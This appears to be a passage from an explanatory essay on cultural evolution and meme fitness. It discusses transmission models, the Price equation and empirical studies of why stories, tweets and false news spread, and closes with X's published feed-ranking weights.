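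Some well-known definitions of cultural fitness fail this test. Ramsey and De Block quote the biologist Peter Richerson, the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the psychologist Alex Mesoudi as tying fitness to the probability that people imitate a variant. That leaves out loss, so it predicts badly whenever people keep meeting the same ideas. Defining fitness as hosts gained over a stated period fixes this, because it includes both imitation and loss. But "fitter" then has no fixed meaning for the two memes in the table until somebody gives the number of rounds.

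### When comparisons do not line up

Strimling and colleagues make a stronger claim about cases where people get only a few chances to learn. They argue that an index of success may be logically impossible in these cases, which would make talk of cultural fitness meaningless, because comparisons between variants may not be transitive. Weight is transitive, so two stones that each balance a third also balance each other. The researchers describe three variants where the first is as fit as each of the others, but the third is fitter than the second. No assignment of one number to each variant can satisfy all three comparisons.

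Ramsey and De Block illustrate the claim with three versions of a joke. The first is hard to learn but so funny that people don't forget it. The other two are only moderately funny, and the third is easier to learn than the second. Ramsey and De Block suppose that each person gets about three chances to learn the joke.

An example with invented numbers shows that this can happen. Each new pupil at a school hears three tellings, each from a random older pupil who knows one of the versions. A pupil picks up version 1 in 35% of hearings and never gives it up. Pupils pick up version 2 in 70% of hearings and version 3 in 90%, but anyone who knows either of these drops it on learning another version. If only versions 1 and 2 circulate, they settle into a stable mixture in which about 36% of the pupils who know the joke tell version 1. Versions 1 and 3 also settle into a mixture, with version 1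 at about 16%. Version 1 can't disappear because, when it is rare, each of its tellers reaches three new pupils on average, and 3 × 0.35, or 1.05, of them learn it. It can't take over either, because most new pupils fail to learn it on any one hearing. If only versions 2 and 3 circulate, version 3 completely replaces version 2.

Strimling and colleagues treat stable coexistence as the sign of equal fitness. By that standard, version 1 is as fit as each of the other two, but those two are not equally fit. Ramsey and De Block reply that it is a mistake to apply a result from one contest to another. Fitness comparisons have to be transitive only within a single setting, which includes the set of competitors, and biologists already accept this. Douglas firs grow fast in sunlight but not in deep shade, so they could coexist with either hemlocks or spruces in a forest where trees occasionally fall.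 It doesn't follow that hemlocks and spruces are equally fit when there are no firs.

Side-blotched lizards are an example within a single species. Males have orange, blue or yellow throats, and each colour goes with a different mating strategy. Orange beats blue, blue beats yellow, and yellow beats orange. The three colours therefore can't be ranked from best to worst, but biologists have not concluded from this that the lizards lack fitness.

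The reply works, but only for a modest version of fitness. Even in the mixture of versions 1 and 2, the two are equally successful only at those proportions. If version 1 fell below 36%, its tellers would gain more successors than the tellers of version 2. Fitness here is a property of a joke among particular rivals at particular frequencies, so a ranking based on separate two-way contests could wrongly predict what happens when all three versions meet. Ramsey and De Block also doubt that many ideas offer people so few chances to learn. That is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between a proverb that people hear all their lives and an anecdote they hear twice.

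### Reconstruction instead of copying

The anthropologist Dan Sperber raised a more basic difficulty. When you hear a story, you infer what the speaker meant, fill the gaps from what you already believe, and later build a new version from what you remember. If many people make similar inferences, their versions will drift towards the same form even when they start from different ones. Sperber and his followers call such a form an attractor. They would say a folk tale stays stable partly because listeners tend to rebuild it in the same way, and they put less emphasis on accurate copying. *Defining and explaining culture* (Sperber and Claidière, 2008) distinguishes these constructive processes from the preservative ones that keep information unchanged.

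According to Henrich and Boyd's *On Modeling Cognition and Culture* (2002), the argument has three conclusions: models that assume replication are inappropriate, selective learning from other people can't explain stable traditions, and such learning can't produce improvements that build up over time. Henrich and Boyd grant the premises for the sake of argument and use mathematical models to show that the conclusions don't follow.

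In one of the models, beliefs about the moon lie between two extremes. One is that the moon has emotions and changes colour with its mood, and the other is that it is a rock whose colour depends on the refraction of light. Intermediate beliefs are possible but hard to think, so people who hear one tend to reconstruct it as one of the extremes. After a while, nearly everybody holds one extreme or the other. Reconstruction keeps the two beliefs distinct, as accurate copying does for genes, so the population behaves much as if it contained two discrete variants. A slight preference for learning from the holders of one belief can then decide which prevails.

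Gabora finds the example unconvincing. She says nobody believes that the moon's colour is 23% emotion and 77% refraction, and that people's ideas usually become more complex as they think about them. Her point weakens the model as psychology but not the logical result, which requires only a few stable forms and a strong tendency to return to them. There must be at least two such forms, because if everyone reconstructed every story into the same one, there would be no variation left for selection to act on.

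Another reason inaccurate learning does less damage than it seems to is that people usually have more than one teacher. In *One cultural parent makes no culture*, Enquist, Strimling and colleagues (2010) show mathematically that a trait persists when the accuracy of copying multiplied by the number of cultural parents exceeds one. Suppose a learner picks up a skill from a skilled teacher with probability 0.9. If everyone has one teacher, the number of skilled people falls by a tenth each generation, leaving about one in two hundred of them after fifty generations. If everyone has two teachers, the skill levels off at about 99% of the population. Even at an accuracy of 0.6, which would ruin any genetic system, the skill persists in 56% of the population with two teachers each.

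The Price equation divides a change into the part that comes from selection and the part that comes from reconstruction. El Mouden, André, Morin and Nettle proposed it in 2014 as a general approach to cultural transmission, in a paper that Nettle cites in his essay. In the form given earlier, w̄Δx̄ = Cov(w, x) + E(wΔx), the first term on the right is selection, the extra success of people who hold the meme. The second is transformation, the change in the meme as it passes from one person to the next.

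Suppose 40% of a population hold a meme and leave 1.5 successors each, while everyone else holds a rival version and leaves 0.9. The average number of successors is 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 1.14, and the covariance is 0.144. If every successor holds the same version as the person they learned from, the second term is zero. The meme's share then rises by 0.144 / 1.14, or 12.6 percentage points, to 52.6%.

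Now suppose that 10% of the meme's copies turn into the rival version. The second term is then 0.4 × 1.5 × (−0.1) = −0.06, which takes away 5.3 percentage points. The share rises only to 47.4%, even though the meme's holders are as successful as before. If 24% of the copies changed, transformation would cancel selection and the share would stay at 40%.

If the 10% rate of change and the numbers of successors stay the same for many rounds, the meme settles at 75%. It could also settle there if each holder of either version left the same number of successors. This would happen if 30% of those who learn from a holder of the rival version reconstructed the meme instead, and 10% of those who learn from a holder of the meme reconstructed the rival. A survey at that point would give the same figure in both cases, although the meme's success would come from selection in the first and attraction in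 the second. Telling them apart requires tracking who learned from whom and comparing what the learners heard with what they now believe.

*Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals* reports a laboratory experiment that came close to isolating attraction. Researchers taught people artificial systems of colour terms from a few labelled examples, then asked them to classify other colours. Their answers became the examples for the next participants. Participants could not choose whom they learned from, so no system could spread by gaining more learners. The systems still came to resemble those of real languages. The paper's mathematical model separates the fitness of each variant from the probability that a learner turns it into another, and in this experiment the changes learners made were enough to produce that resemblance.

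Gabora thinks this sort of change rules out natural selection in culture altogether. A woman's children inherit her genes but not her tattoo, and Darwin's theory explains how species can adapt even though each generation discards such acquired changes. But people who pass on an idea also pass on the changes they have made to it. Such changes can accumulate much faster than selection can act, and she argues that selection explains something only where they are negligible. People also change ideas on purpose, by thinking about a problem and trying a few intelligent solutions, whereas biological mutation is close to random.

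The example with 40% and 10% shows that "negligible" is too strict a requirement. Transformation removed less than half of the effect of selection, so the meme's share still rose. But Gabora is right about the origin of many cultural features. If a composer deliberately writes a catchy jingle, her skill explains why it is catchy, and its fitness explains only why more people came to know it. Ramsey and De Block similarly advise leaving deliberate invention out of an idea's fitness.

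How much fitness explains will therefore vary from idea to idea. Nettle regards this variation as the real obstacle to a single Darwinian theory of culture, because cultural cases differ greatly in how closely they resemble genetic inheritance. A photocopied letter resembles it closely, while a political argument that every listener restates in their own words hardly does. Any prediction about the argument would have to rest mainly on how people are likely to change it.

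### Culture as ecology

In *The ecological approach to culture* (2025), Nicolas Baumard and Jean-Baptiste André start from the fitness of people instead, and argue that ecological theory is sufficient to explain culture. In Garfield's (2025) summary, culture is the ecological legacy of individuals' adaptive behaviour. People make tools, stories and institutions for their own purposes, and these become part of the surroundings in which others live and make decisions, as a beaver dam changes the stream for the animals that come later. On this view, culture does not require a second system of inheritance alongside genes.

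The relevant quantity in this account is inclusive fitness, which covers an individual's effect on its own reproduction and on that of its relatives. Iritani and West, in *Using inclusive fitness and eco-evolutionary theory to model cultural evolution*, support the approach and suggest a way to make it mathematical. Biologists already have models in which a population alters its environment, which in turn changes how the population evolves. Culture could take the place of the environment in these models. Like many ecological conditions, fashions change much faster than gene frequencies. Iritani and West add that the established methods avoid counting the same influence twice, once as a direct effect of a person and again as an effect of the culture that person helped to create.

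*Ecology and the production of cultural materials*, another comment from 2025, supports the approach for a different reason. It argues that the approach avoids the ambiguities of saying that people "inherit" cultural materials and directs attention to why people produce them. Its examples are violence between groups and mystical explanations of misfortune. Someone who blames a neighbour's witchcraft for an illness may have something to gain from the accusation, and counting how many people believe it would not reveal that motive.

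The main disagreement is about transmission, as the title of Tennie (2025), *Ecological frameworks should not deny the importance of transmission*, makes plain. An ecological explanation of the luck letter, for example, might begin with people's fear of misfortune and the low cost of posting a few copies. That would explain why anyone complied, but not by itself why one wording spread further than millions of others that appealed to the same fear. Explaining that requires knowing which text each person received and what they sent on.

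Baumard and André's account may still be right about why people adopt some ideas and drop others. If so, the probabilities of adoption and loss would depend on what ideas do for the people who use or promote them, but one could still calculate a meme's growth from those probabilities. Even Iritani and West say that the roles of individual and culture in their models are interchangeable, so a modeller can take a culture-centred view of the same process. The ecological account instead denies that the fitness of ideas is an independent force that could explain culture without reference to people's interests.

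## What makes ideas spread

Calculating an idea's fitness requires empirical estimates of how likely people are to adopt it, keep it and pass it on. Researchers have mostly studied how people pass ideas on, because this leaves records. They have asked people which stories they would retell, and counted e-mails, reposts and downloads. These counts give little information about whether people believe or remember an idea, so they are better evidence of how often it is copied than of how many people adopt it.

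### Disgust, anger and awe

An urban legend is a story that people tell as true although it usually isn't. In the 1970s, for example, Americans told one another that McDonald's bulked out its hamburgers with ground earthworms. Heath, Bell and Sternberg (2001), in *Emotional Selection in Memes*, asked whether such legends survive because they seem true and useful or because they provoke strong emotions. They tested disgust because it is not obvious that people would want to share it.

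One experiment used 12 legends drawn at random from a collection of 76, each in a mild, an intermediate and a strong version. In the intermediate version of one legend, a man drinks a soda that has a dead rat at the bottom. In the mild version he notices the smell and drinks nothing, and in the strong version he also swallows pieces of the rat. Each of 42 students read all 12 stories at one level of disgust and rated on a seven-point scale how willing they would be to pass them on. The strong versions scored 0.71 points higher than the mild ones overall, and higher in 10 of the 12 legends. The intermediate versions scored about the same as the mild ones.

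People may not retell the stories they say they would, so the researchers also counted how many of ten urban legend websites listed each of the 76 stories. They then counted the types of disgusting content in each story, such as contact with rats or eating something foul. Each additional type raised the chance of a listing on another site by about 20%. A listing is a reasonable sign of wide circulation, because the owners of these sites collect and debunk legends that are already well known. But all 76 stories contained something disgusting, so the comparison can't show whether disgusting legends spread more widely than other kinds. Disgust also seems to help people remember stories. When experimenters had people retell stories along a chain, the disgusting ones survived better.

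*What Makes Online Content Viral* (Berger and Milkman, 2011) examines which newspaper articles readers share by e-mail. For three months in 2008, a program visited the *New York Times* home page every 15 minutes. It recorded 6,956 articles, 20% of which reached the newspaper's list of most e-mailed articles. Software counted the positive and negative words in each article, and human raters scored a random sample of 2,566 articles for the emotions they evoked and for interest, surprise and practical value. Berger and Milkman then estimated how much an article's probability of reaching the list changed when one of these scores was a standard deviation above average.

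| Feature of the article | Change in the probability of reaching the list |
|---|---|
| Anger | +34% |
| Awe | +30% |
| Practical value | +30% |
| Interest | +25% |
| Anxiety | +21% |
| Surprise | +14% |
| Positive wording | +13% |
| Sadness | −16% |

These are relative changes, so an article with a 20% chance would have about a 27% chance if it evoked that much more anger. Berger and Milkman attribute the pattern to arousal. Anger, awe and anxiety make people more inclined to act, including by sharing, whereas sadness makes them passive. In a small experiment, 45 people read about an airline whose baggage handlers damaged a band's guitars. Those who read that the airline refused to pay rated their willingness to share the story at 5.71 out of 7, compared with 3.37 for those who read that it was willing to help pay. The angrier readers also reported feeling more energetic, and this difference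 statistically accounted for much of the effect. But these readers also had more reason to warn their friends about the airline.

Disgust had no detectable effect on whether articles reached the list, perhaps because the *New York Times* rarely publishes anything disgusting. The emotional scores were weak predictors of which articles would reach it, with a value of 0.07 on a scale from 0 (no help) to 1 (perfect prediction). Adding topic, length, author, home page position and other features raised this to 0.36.

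### Moral words and the letters X, Y and Z

People also share political messages to show where they stand. Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017), in *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, analysed 563,312 Twitter messages about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They counted moral-emotional words, such as "hate", which appear in both a dictionary of moral terms and a dictionary of emotional ones. Each additional moral-emotional word was associated with 19% more reposts for gun control, 17% for same-sex marriage and 24% for climate change. The effects multiply, so at the average of 20%, a message with three such words would get about 73% more reposts than one with none. Words that were only moral or only emotional had smaller and less consistent effects.

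Which emotions helped messages spread depended on the topic. Messages with negative moral-emotional words were reposted more in the climate debate but less in the same-sex marriage debate, where most messages were celebrating. For gun control and climate change, the effect was stronger among users on the author's own political side than among opponents. As in the newspaper study, sadder messages were shared less.

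Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, reproduced these results from the original data and applied the method to six other collections of tweets. Moral-emotional words predicted more reposts in only two: the tweets about COVID-19 and those about the Mueller investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 American election. In the COVID-19 tweets, the effect nearly disappeared once the researchers controlled for features such as the author's number of followers.

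They then tested a deliberately absurd theory, that people repost messages because they contain the letters X, Y and Z. The number of these letters predicted more reposts in four of the six collections. In tweets about the #MeToo movement, each additional letter predicted 13% more reposts. In five of the six collections, the number of these letters predicted reposts better than the number of moral-emotional words did. Nobody thinks the letters cause sharing, and the count may partly reflect length, since longer messages contain more of every letter. If a meaningless variable can pass the same statistical test, passing it is weak evidence that moral words cause sharing.

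Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025) responded with more data in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*. They repeated the original analysis on 849,266 new messages, publicly registering their plan beforehand so that they couldn't choose a favourable method later, and found a 15% increase per word. They also combined 27 studies from five laboratories, with 4.8 million observations in total, and estimated a 12% increase (95% confidence interval 6% to 19%). The original figure of 20% was therefore probably too high, but there is an association on average. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*, a study of Chinese social media, describes the effect as dependent on conditions, which fits Burton and colleagues' mixed results.

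Experiments can answer the objection about the letters, but more messages can't, because a spurious correlation can also recur in new data. In *Social identity shapes antecedents and functional outcomes*, Brady and Van Bavel report five experiments with 2,498 participants in which adding moral-emotional expressions to political messages made people more inclined to share them. This is good evidence of a causal effect, but only on what people say they would share. The number of reposts on a real platform also depends on who follows the message's author and which messages the platform's ranking algorithm displays.

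### The same songs in parallel worlds

An idea's content only partly explains why it spreads, because people also look at what others have chosen. Normally nobody can measure how much this matters, since each song or story spreads only once. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), the sociologists Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts got around this by letting the same songs spread separately in several groups of listeners.

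They set up a website where 14,341 participants, mostly teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands, so their choices were independent. The others entered one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how many earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every world began with no downloads, and participants were assigned to worlds at random, so differences between worlds could come only from chance and from how people reacted to earlier choices.

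When participants could see the download counts, popular songs became more popular, and unpopular songs less popular, than they were among the independent listeners. Success also became harder to predict. One song, "Lockdown" by the band 52metro, came 26th of 48 among the independent listeners, but first in one world and 40th in another. Both effects were stronger in a second version of the experiment, where the website ranked the songs by downloads instead of scattering them over a grid. Quality, measured by the independent listeners' choices, still mattered. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but most songs could end up almost anywhere.

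A simple model shows how much difference early choices can make. Suppose two songs are equally good and each has one download. Each new listener downloads one of them, choosing each song with a probability equal to its current share of the downloads. Each song's share eventually settles, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100%. In half of all runs of the model, the leading song ends up with at least three-quarters of the downloads.

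Salganik and Watts later reversed the download ranking partway through an experiment, so that new participants believed the least popular songs were the most popular. Some songs kept much of their false popularity, but the best ones gradually recovered. The songs' own appeal therefore still affected their popularity despite social influence, although a short record of downloads could easily have hidden this.

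The participants had no money at stake and didn't know the songs, so they may have relied on the counts more than people do when choosing a religion or a surgical technique. They also didn't pass the songs to anyone, so the experiment measured only how other people's adoption affects one's own, which is one part of how ideas spread.

### Viral hits without better memes

In the music experiment, some songs were more appealing than others. Lilian Weng, Alessandro Flammini, Alessandro Vespignani and Filippo Menczer (2012) asked in *Competition among memes in a world with limited attention* whether memes need to differ in appeal for some to spread more than others. They simulated a social network in which no meme is more interesting than any other, and users either post something new or repost something they have seen. Each user has a screen that shows recent messages from the people they follow,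 and new messages push old ones off it.

A few memes nevertheless became very popular, while most disappeared quickly. The simulated popularity resembled that of real hashtags, the labels Twitter users attach to their messages. The result depended on both limited attention and the structure of the network. Popularity became less unequal when the researchers replaced the real pattern of followers with random connections, or let messages stay on the screen longer.

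A simple calculation shows how limited attention can make a few memes spread widely even when all are equally good. If people's screens have a fixed number of places, a new repost can appear only by displacing another message, so each message can lead to only about one repost on average. Suppose the number of reposts each post gets follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent rare events, with an average of exactly one. About 37% of memes then get no reposts. But out of 1,000 equally good memes, chance alone would take about 80 to a total of at least 100 posts, and about eight to at least 10,000.

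Weng and her co-authors' model means that we can't infer differences in fitness from unequal popularity alone. If one hashtag has 10,000 times as many uses as another, that doesn't show that it is fitter, let alone 10,000 times fitter. But the model doesn't show that real memes are equally good either. Other models in which quality matters could produce the same distribution of popularity, and the experiments on disgust and moral language give direct evidence that content makes a difference.

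Popularity is better evidence when something has had several independent chances to succeed. If two songs were equally good, the chance that the same one would lead in all eight of Salganik's worlds would be only 1 in 128. A proverb that has caught on separately in many villages provides similar evidence. A single hit shows that the meme could spread in that population, but because outcomes vary so widely, its expected spread could be anything from slightly below average to exceptionally high.

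### True and false news

The best-known study of whether truth helps an idea spread is Vosoughi, Roy and Aral's *The spread of true and false news online* (2018), which traced about 126,000 stories that some three million people shared on Twitter from 2006 to 2017. A story could start several cascades, each made up of an original tweet and all the reposts that descend from it. The top 1% of false cascades reached between 1,000 and 100,000 people, while true ones rarely reached more than 1,000.

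Vosoughi and colleagues classified stories as true or false using the verdicts of six fact-checking organisations, which agreed on 95% to 98% of classifications. False stories spread farther, faster, deeper and more broadly than true ones in every category, and the difference was largest for politics. Depth is the number of reposts in a row, and breadth is the largest number of people at any one step. After controlling for user characteristics, they estimated that people were 70% more likely to repost a false story than a true one. Automated accounts spread true and false stories at the same rate, so people were responsible for the difference. The researchers suggested that novelty was a cause, since the false stories seemed newer to readers.

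Fact-checkers choose claims that people are already arguing about, so the true stories in this comparison are confirmed rumours, which may spread quite differently from a weather forecast or an election result. The team repeated its analysis on a second set of rumours, which students classified and no fact-checking organisation had examined, and found similar results. This reduces the concern that the fact-checkers' choices skewed the findings, but both sets contain only rumours, not the full range of what people read.

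Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, pointed out that a cascade's size, depth and breadth aren't independent. A large cascade has to be deep or broad, and is usually both. When they compared true and false cascades of the same size, the differences in shape disappeared. Stanford News (2021) explains that if a true story and a false one had each reached 100 people, nobody could tell from the pattern of reposts which was which. The differences in shape remained for other kinds of content, such as videos and petitions.

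A cascade of three posts shows why size can hide the mechanism of spread. Suppose each post gets a Poisson-distributed number of reposts with an average of R. The cascade is either a chain, in which the second post leads to the third, or a fork, in which both reposts come from the original. The probability of a chain is R²e^(−3R), and the probability of a fork is half that, so chains are twice as common as forks whatever R is. A higher R makes large cascades more common, but it doesn't change the proportions of different shapes among cascades of a given size.

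Juul and Ugander conclude that true and false news probably spread by similar mechanisms and differ mainly in how infectious they are, with false news still spreading farther. Even a modest difference in R, the average number of reposts per post, can greatly change the size of a cascade. When R is below one, the average cascade in this model contains 1/(1 − R) posts, so raising R from 0.90 to 0.95 doubles the average from 10 posts to 20. The finding undermines a proposal to warn users about stories that had passed through unusually long chains of people, because the warnings would pick out popular stories, whether true or false.

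Data from other countries fit the original result only in part. *A study on information disorders on social networks* (2023) covers Chilean Twitter during the protests that began in 2019 and the COVID-19 pandemic. False content took two hours to engage 3,000 users and true content took six, but some true content about COVID-19 eventually spread much further. In one measurement, the largest true cascade had a size of 14,237, compared with 3,570 for the largest false one. Whether true or false content spread better therefore depends on when spread is measured.

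*Reconstruction of the socio-semantic dynamics of political activist Twitter networks* reports that false stories during France's 2017 presidential election averaged 27.3 shares each, while articles debunking such stories averaged 7.1. Users shared the false stories only 4,888 times in a collection of 60 million tweets. A false story can therefore be shared more than its correction while both remain rare, although the researchers' list of unreliable sites may have missed many false stories.

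*Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false social media* reports that positive wording is associated with larger cascades for false rumours, and negative wording with larger cascades for true ones. Anger and fear therefore can't fully explain why falsehoods spread.

### Whether selection for spread is indifferent to truth

In Stanford Magazine's *Legendary Subjects*, Chip Heath said of urban legends, "They're selected not because they're true, but because they punch emotional buttons." Many writers on memes draw a more general conclusion, that selection favours ideas that spread regardless of whether they are true or good for the people who hold them. They argue that people adopt ideas that appeal to them, that appeal is only partly correlated with truth or benefit, and that selection acts on appeal alone.

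Nobody disputes that an idea's appeal affects whether people adopt it, if "appeal" means everything about the idea that inclines them to do so. There is also good evidence that appeal is partly correlated with plausibility and practical value. In a sample of 112 legends, Heath and colleagues found that students were more willing to pass on legends they thought plausible, and plausibility had a slightly larger effect than disgust. But in the experiment with rewritten legends, people most wanted to pass on the most disgusting versions, although these were also the least plausible. Practical value helped newspaper articles reach the most e-mailed list but did not affect whether people would pass on the legends.

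Stubbersfield, Flynn and Tehrani (2017) review five kinds of content that may help a story spread: information relevant to survival, information about social relationships, emotional content, slightly counter-intuitive ideas, and details that fit a stereotype. An interest in survival information probably benefits people on the whole, but a detail that fits a stereotype is easy to accept and remember whether or not it is accurate.

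When truth is only partly correlated with appeal, true claims can be more likely than false ones to have some appeal and still be rare among the most appealing claims. Suppose there are 1,000 true claims and 1,000 false ones, and that 300 of the true claims and 200 of the false ones have some appeal. If all the appealing claims spread, 60% of what people hear will be true, compared with 50% of all the claims. If only the 50 most appealing claims spread, they might consist of 10 true claims and 40 false ones, so only 20% of what people hear would be true. False claims could dominate this group because someone who invents a story can choose whatever details will excite an audience, while someone who reports an event has to work with what happened.

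The claim that selection acts on appeal alone is harder to defend. The music experiment showed that chance also plays a large part, although chance doesn't favour truth either. More importantly, people often find out whether an idea works after they have adopted it. Suppose that each month 40% of those who don't hold a false tip for removing stains adopt it, and 40% of those who hold it try it and drop it. By the formula for adoption and loss, a / (a + l), the tip settles at 50% of the population. A false story about a medieval king might be just as appealing, but nobody has occasion to test it. If only 5% of its holders drop it each month, it settles at 89%. Both ideas are false and equally easy to adopt, and the tip settles at a lower level only because people who try it find that it doesn't work.

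In his essay *Viruses of the Mind* (1993), Dawkins compared religious faith to a computer virus, which spreads because computers readily copy and obey instructions. He argued that children's minds are similarly open to instruction, and that the teaching that it is a virtue to believe without evidence protects some doctrines. He did not consider scientific ideas viruses, although they also spread from mind to mind, because scientists select them for qualities such as testability, consistency and supporting evidence.

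Whether an idea is true or beneficial affects its spread only if it changes how many people adopt the idea, how long they keep it or how often they pass it on. This effect is often large for recipes and surgical techniques, but very small for legends about distant events.

### Helpful, neutral and parasitic memes

Memes can spread equally well whether they help their hosts, harm them or do neither, so the philosopher Daniel Dennett sorts them in *Breaking the Spell* (2006) as biologists sort organisms that live on or in others. Mutualists benefit their hosts, commensals neither help nor harm them, and parasites harm them. Handwashing is a mutualist, a tune that someone hums without noticing is probably a commensal, and a fad for a dangerous diet is a parasite.

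Evidence that a meme spreads does not show whether it is parasitic. That requires comparing how people who hold the meme fare with how they would have fared without it. This is difficult even for religion, the main example for both Dawkins and Dennett. Dawkins treats faith as an infection, but a religion that takes up its followers' time and money may also give them comfort, friends and help in a crisis. Dennett leaves open whether particular religions are mutualists, commensals or parasites. The same meme can also belong to different classes for different people. A fasting rule that is harmless to most members of a congregation may be dangerous to someone with diabetes.

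Dawkins's comparison with viruses is more useful for describing memes that contain an instruction to spread them, such as chain letters, than for explaining religion in general. A virus harms its host as it copies itself. To show that a doctrine does the same, one would have to show that the features that harm its believers also make it spread.

### What people filter out

In *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), the anthropologist Dan Sperber and six colleagues, including the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, argue that people have ways of guarding against misinformation. This challenges comparisons with infection, which suggest that people catch ideas without much choice. They reason from evolution that if listeners were regularly worse off for believing what others told them, they would have stopped listening, and speaking would have become pointless. Because human communication has lasted, listeners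 must be able to filter what they hear well enough to benefit on average.

People filter what they hear by judging whether the speaker is competent and means well, and whether the claim fits what they already believe. When these judgments conflict, they may ask for reasons. You would probably believe a neighbour who said your street was closed, but not if he said it had moved to another city.

In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), Mercier draws on this theory to argue that people are much less gullible than stories of mass persuasion suggest, and that many who repeat a false rumour don't believe it in the way they believe ordinary facts. In 2016, a false rumour spread that powerful people were running a child-abuse ring from a pizzeria in Washington. One man went there with a rifle to free the children he thought were held there. But most of the people who said they believed the rumour did nothing,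 and some left the restaurant a one-star review. People who were certain that children were captive in the basement would be very unlikely to respond that way.

If Mercier is right, far fewer people adopt false ideas than share them. The Twitter studies counted reposts, and people may repost a story because it is funny, to annoy their opponents or to ask whether it is true. By the definition used here, a rumour that people pass on without believing has gained few hosts as a belief, however often they repeat it. It may have gained more hosts as a story, since people can remember and enjoy a story without believing it.

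Vigilance also raises the correlation between an idea's appeal and its truth, but how much depends on the subject. People filter claims best when they know something about the subject and would suffer from a mistake, as with a claim about their own street or salary. They have less reason to check a legend about a stranger, and often no means of doing so. Comparing a claim with existing beliefs tests its plausibility rather than its truth. This screens out many falsehoods when those beliefs are accurate, but mistaken beliefs lead people to accept claims that agree with them and reject corrections. Someone who thinks vaccines are poisonous will find a false report of injuries more plausible than a true report of safety.

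The objection is stronger against the claim that selection operates regardless of the host's good. Vigilance would have evolved because being misled is harmful, so it should work best against falsehoods that harm the people who believe them. The falsehoods people still accept should tend to do them little harm. This makes seriously parasitic memes less likely, but still possible. For example, an untested cure may appeal to a desperate patient, who may die of the disease before finding out that the cure doesn't work.

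Vigilance also does little to protect third parties. The people who repeated the rumour about the pizzeria had little reason to check it, because they lost almost nothing by spreading it. The staff never believed the rumour, but they had to face an armed man because of it.

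## How engagement metrics relate to spread

The number of people who repost a rumour depends partly on how many see it. On most large platforms, a program fills each user's feed, the list of posts on the opening screen, mainly with posts the user is likely to react to. Platforms record these reactions as engagement metrics, which are counts of things such as clicks, likes, comments, reshares and seconds of viewing. These counts are an imperfect measure of spread, because some engaging posts spread poorly and some less engaging posts spread well. Engagement also affects spread, because the program shows engaging posts to more people.

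### How X ranks posts

X, formerly Twitter, publishes much of the code behind its default feed, "For You". xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* describes an early 2026 version of the feed, which combines posts from accounts the user follows with posts that a model finds elsewhere on the platform. On 13 August 2026, X released a much fuller version of the code that included the numbers it uses to rank posts. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) explains how the parts fit together.

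When a user opens the feed, the system narrows millions of posts down to a small selection. It removes duplicates, posts the user has already seen, posts more than 48 hours old and posts from accounts the user has blocked. A model called Phoenix then estimates how likely this particular user is to like each remaining post, reply to it, report it and so on. The system multiplies each probability p by a fixed weight w and adds up the results:

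score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

The posts with the highest scores go to the top, apart from some later adjustments. These were the main weights in the August release:

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Opening a photo or video | 0.05 |
| Following a link to another site | 0.2 |
| Clicking on the post | 0.4 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Replying, quoting or sending by private message | 5 |
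| Copying the link to share it | 20 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Choosing "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

The weights in the code multiply the probability that one viewer will take an action, such as liking or reporting a post, not the number of people who have taken it. An average viewer is over a thousand times less likely to report a post than to like it, so reports would hardly affect the score without a very large weight. Some readers of the code concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, and the developers added a comment the next day to correct them.

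Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a photograph of a friend's garden, a 0.5% chance of replying to it, a 1% chance of reposting it and a 0.1% chance of choosing "not interested". The photograph scores 0.05 + 0.025 + 0.01 − 0.043, or about 0.04. For a post insulting the user's political party, the chances might be 2%, 5%, 1% and 0.3%, in the same order. That post scores 0.01 + 0.25 + 0.01 − 0.13, or 0.14. It ranks above the photograph because the user is more likely to reply to it, probably to argue. If its chance of "not interested" were 0.6%, its score would fall to about 0.01 and the photograph would rank first.

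The system then multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75, and lowers the scores of further posts by the same author so that no one author fills the feed. Another program spaces out similar posts, even if this moves some high-scoring posts lower down.

Platforms often change their weights, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* noted after an earlier release in 2023. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, which tracks the code unofficially with the help of an AI model, reports that by late 2026 the weight of a like had risen to 0.708 and that of "not interested" had gone from −43.2 to −55.72. Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that X withheld the programs that predict whether a post breaks its rules, saying that spammers could use them to avoid detection.

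### What each reaction records

Heylighen's four stages in the spread of an idea are assimilation, retention, expression and transmission. Most engagement metrics relate to one or two of these stages, and each metric leaves something important unknown.

| Metric | Stage | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing time | Attention, the first step of assimilation | Whether the viewer understood or believed the post |
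| Like | Acceptance at most | Whether the viewer agreed, laughed or wanted to please the author |
| Comment or reply | Expression | Whether the comment repeats the idea or disputes it |
| Reshare or copied link | Expression and transmission | Whether the sharer believes the idea, and whether anyone else takes it up |
| Follow | Future exposure to the author | Whether the follower holds any particular idea |
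| "Not interested" or block | Rejection | Whether the viewer objects to the idea or to the author |
| Bookmark | Possibly retention | Whether the viewer ever comes back to it |

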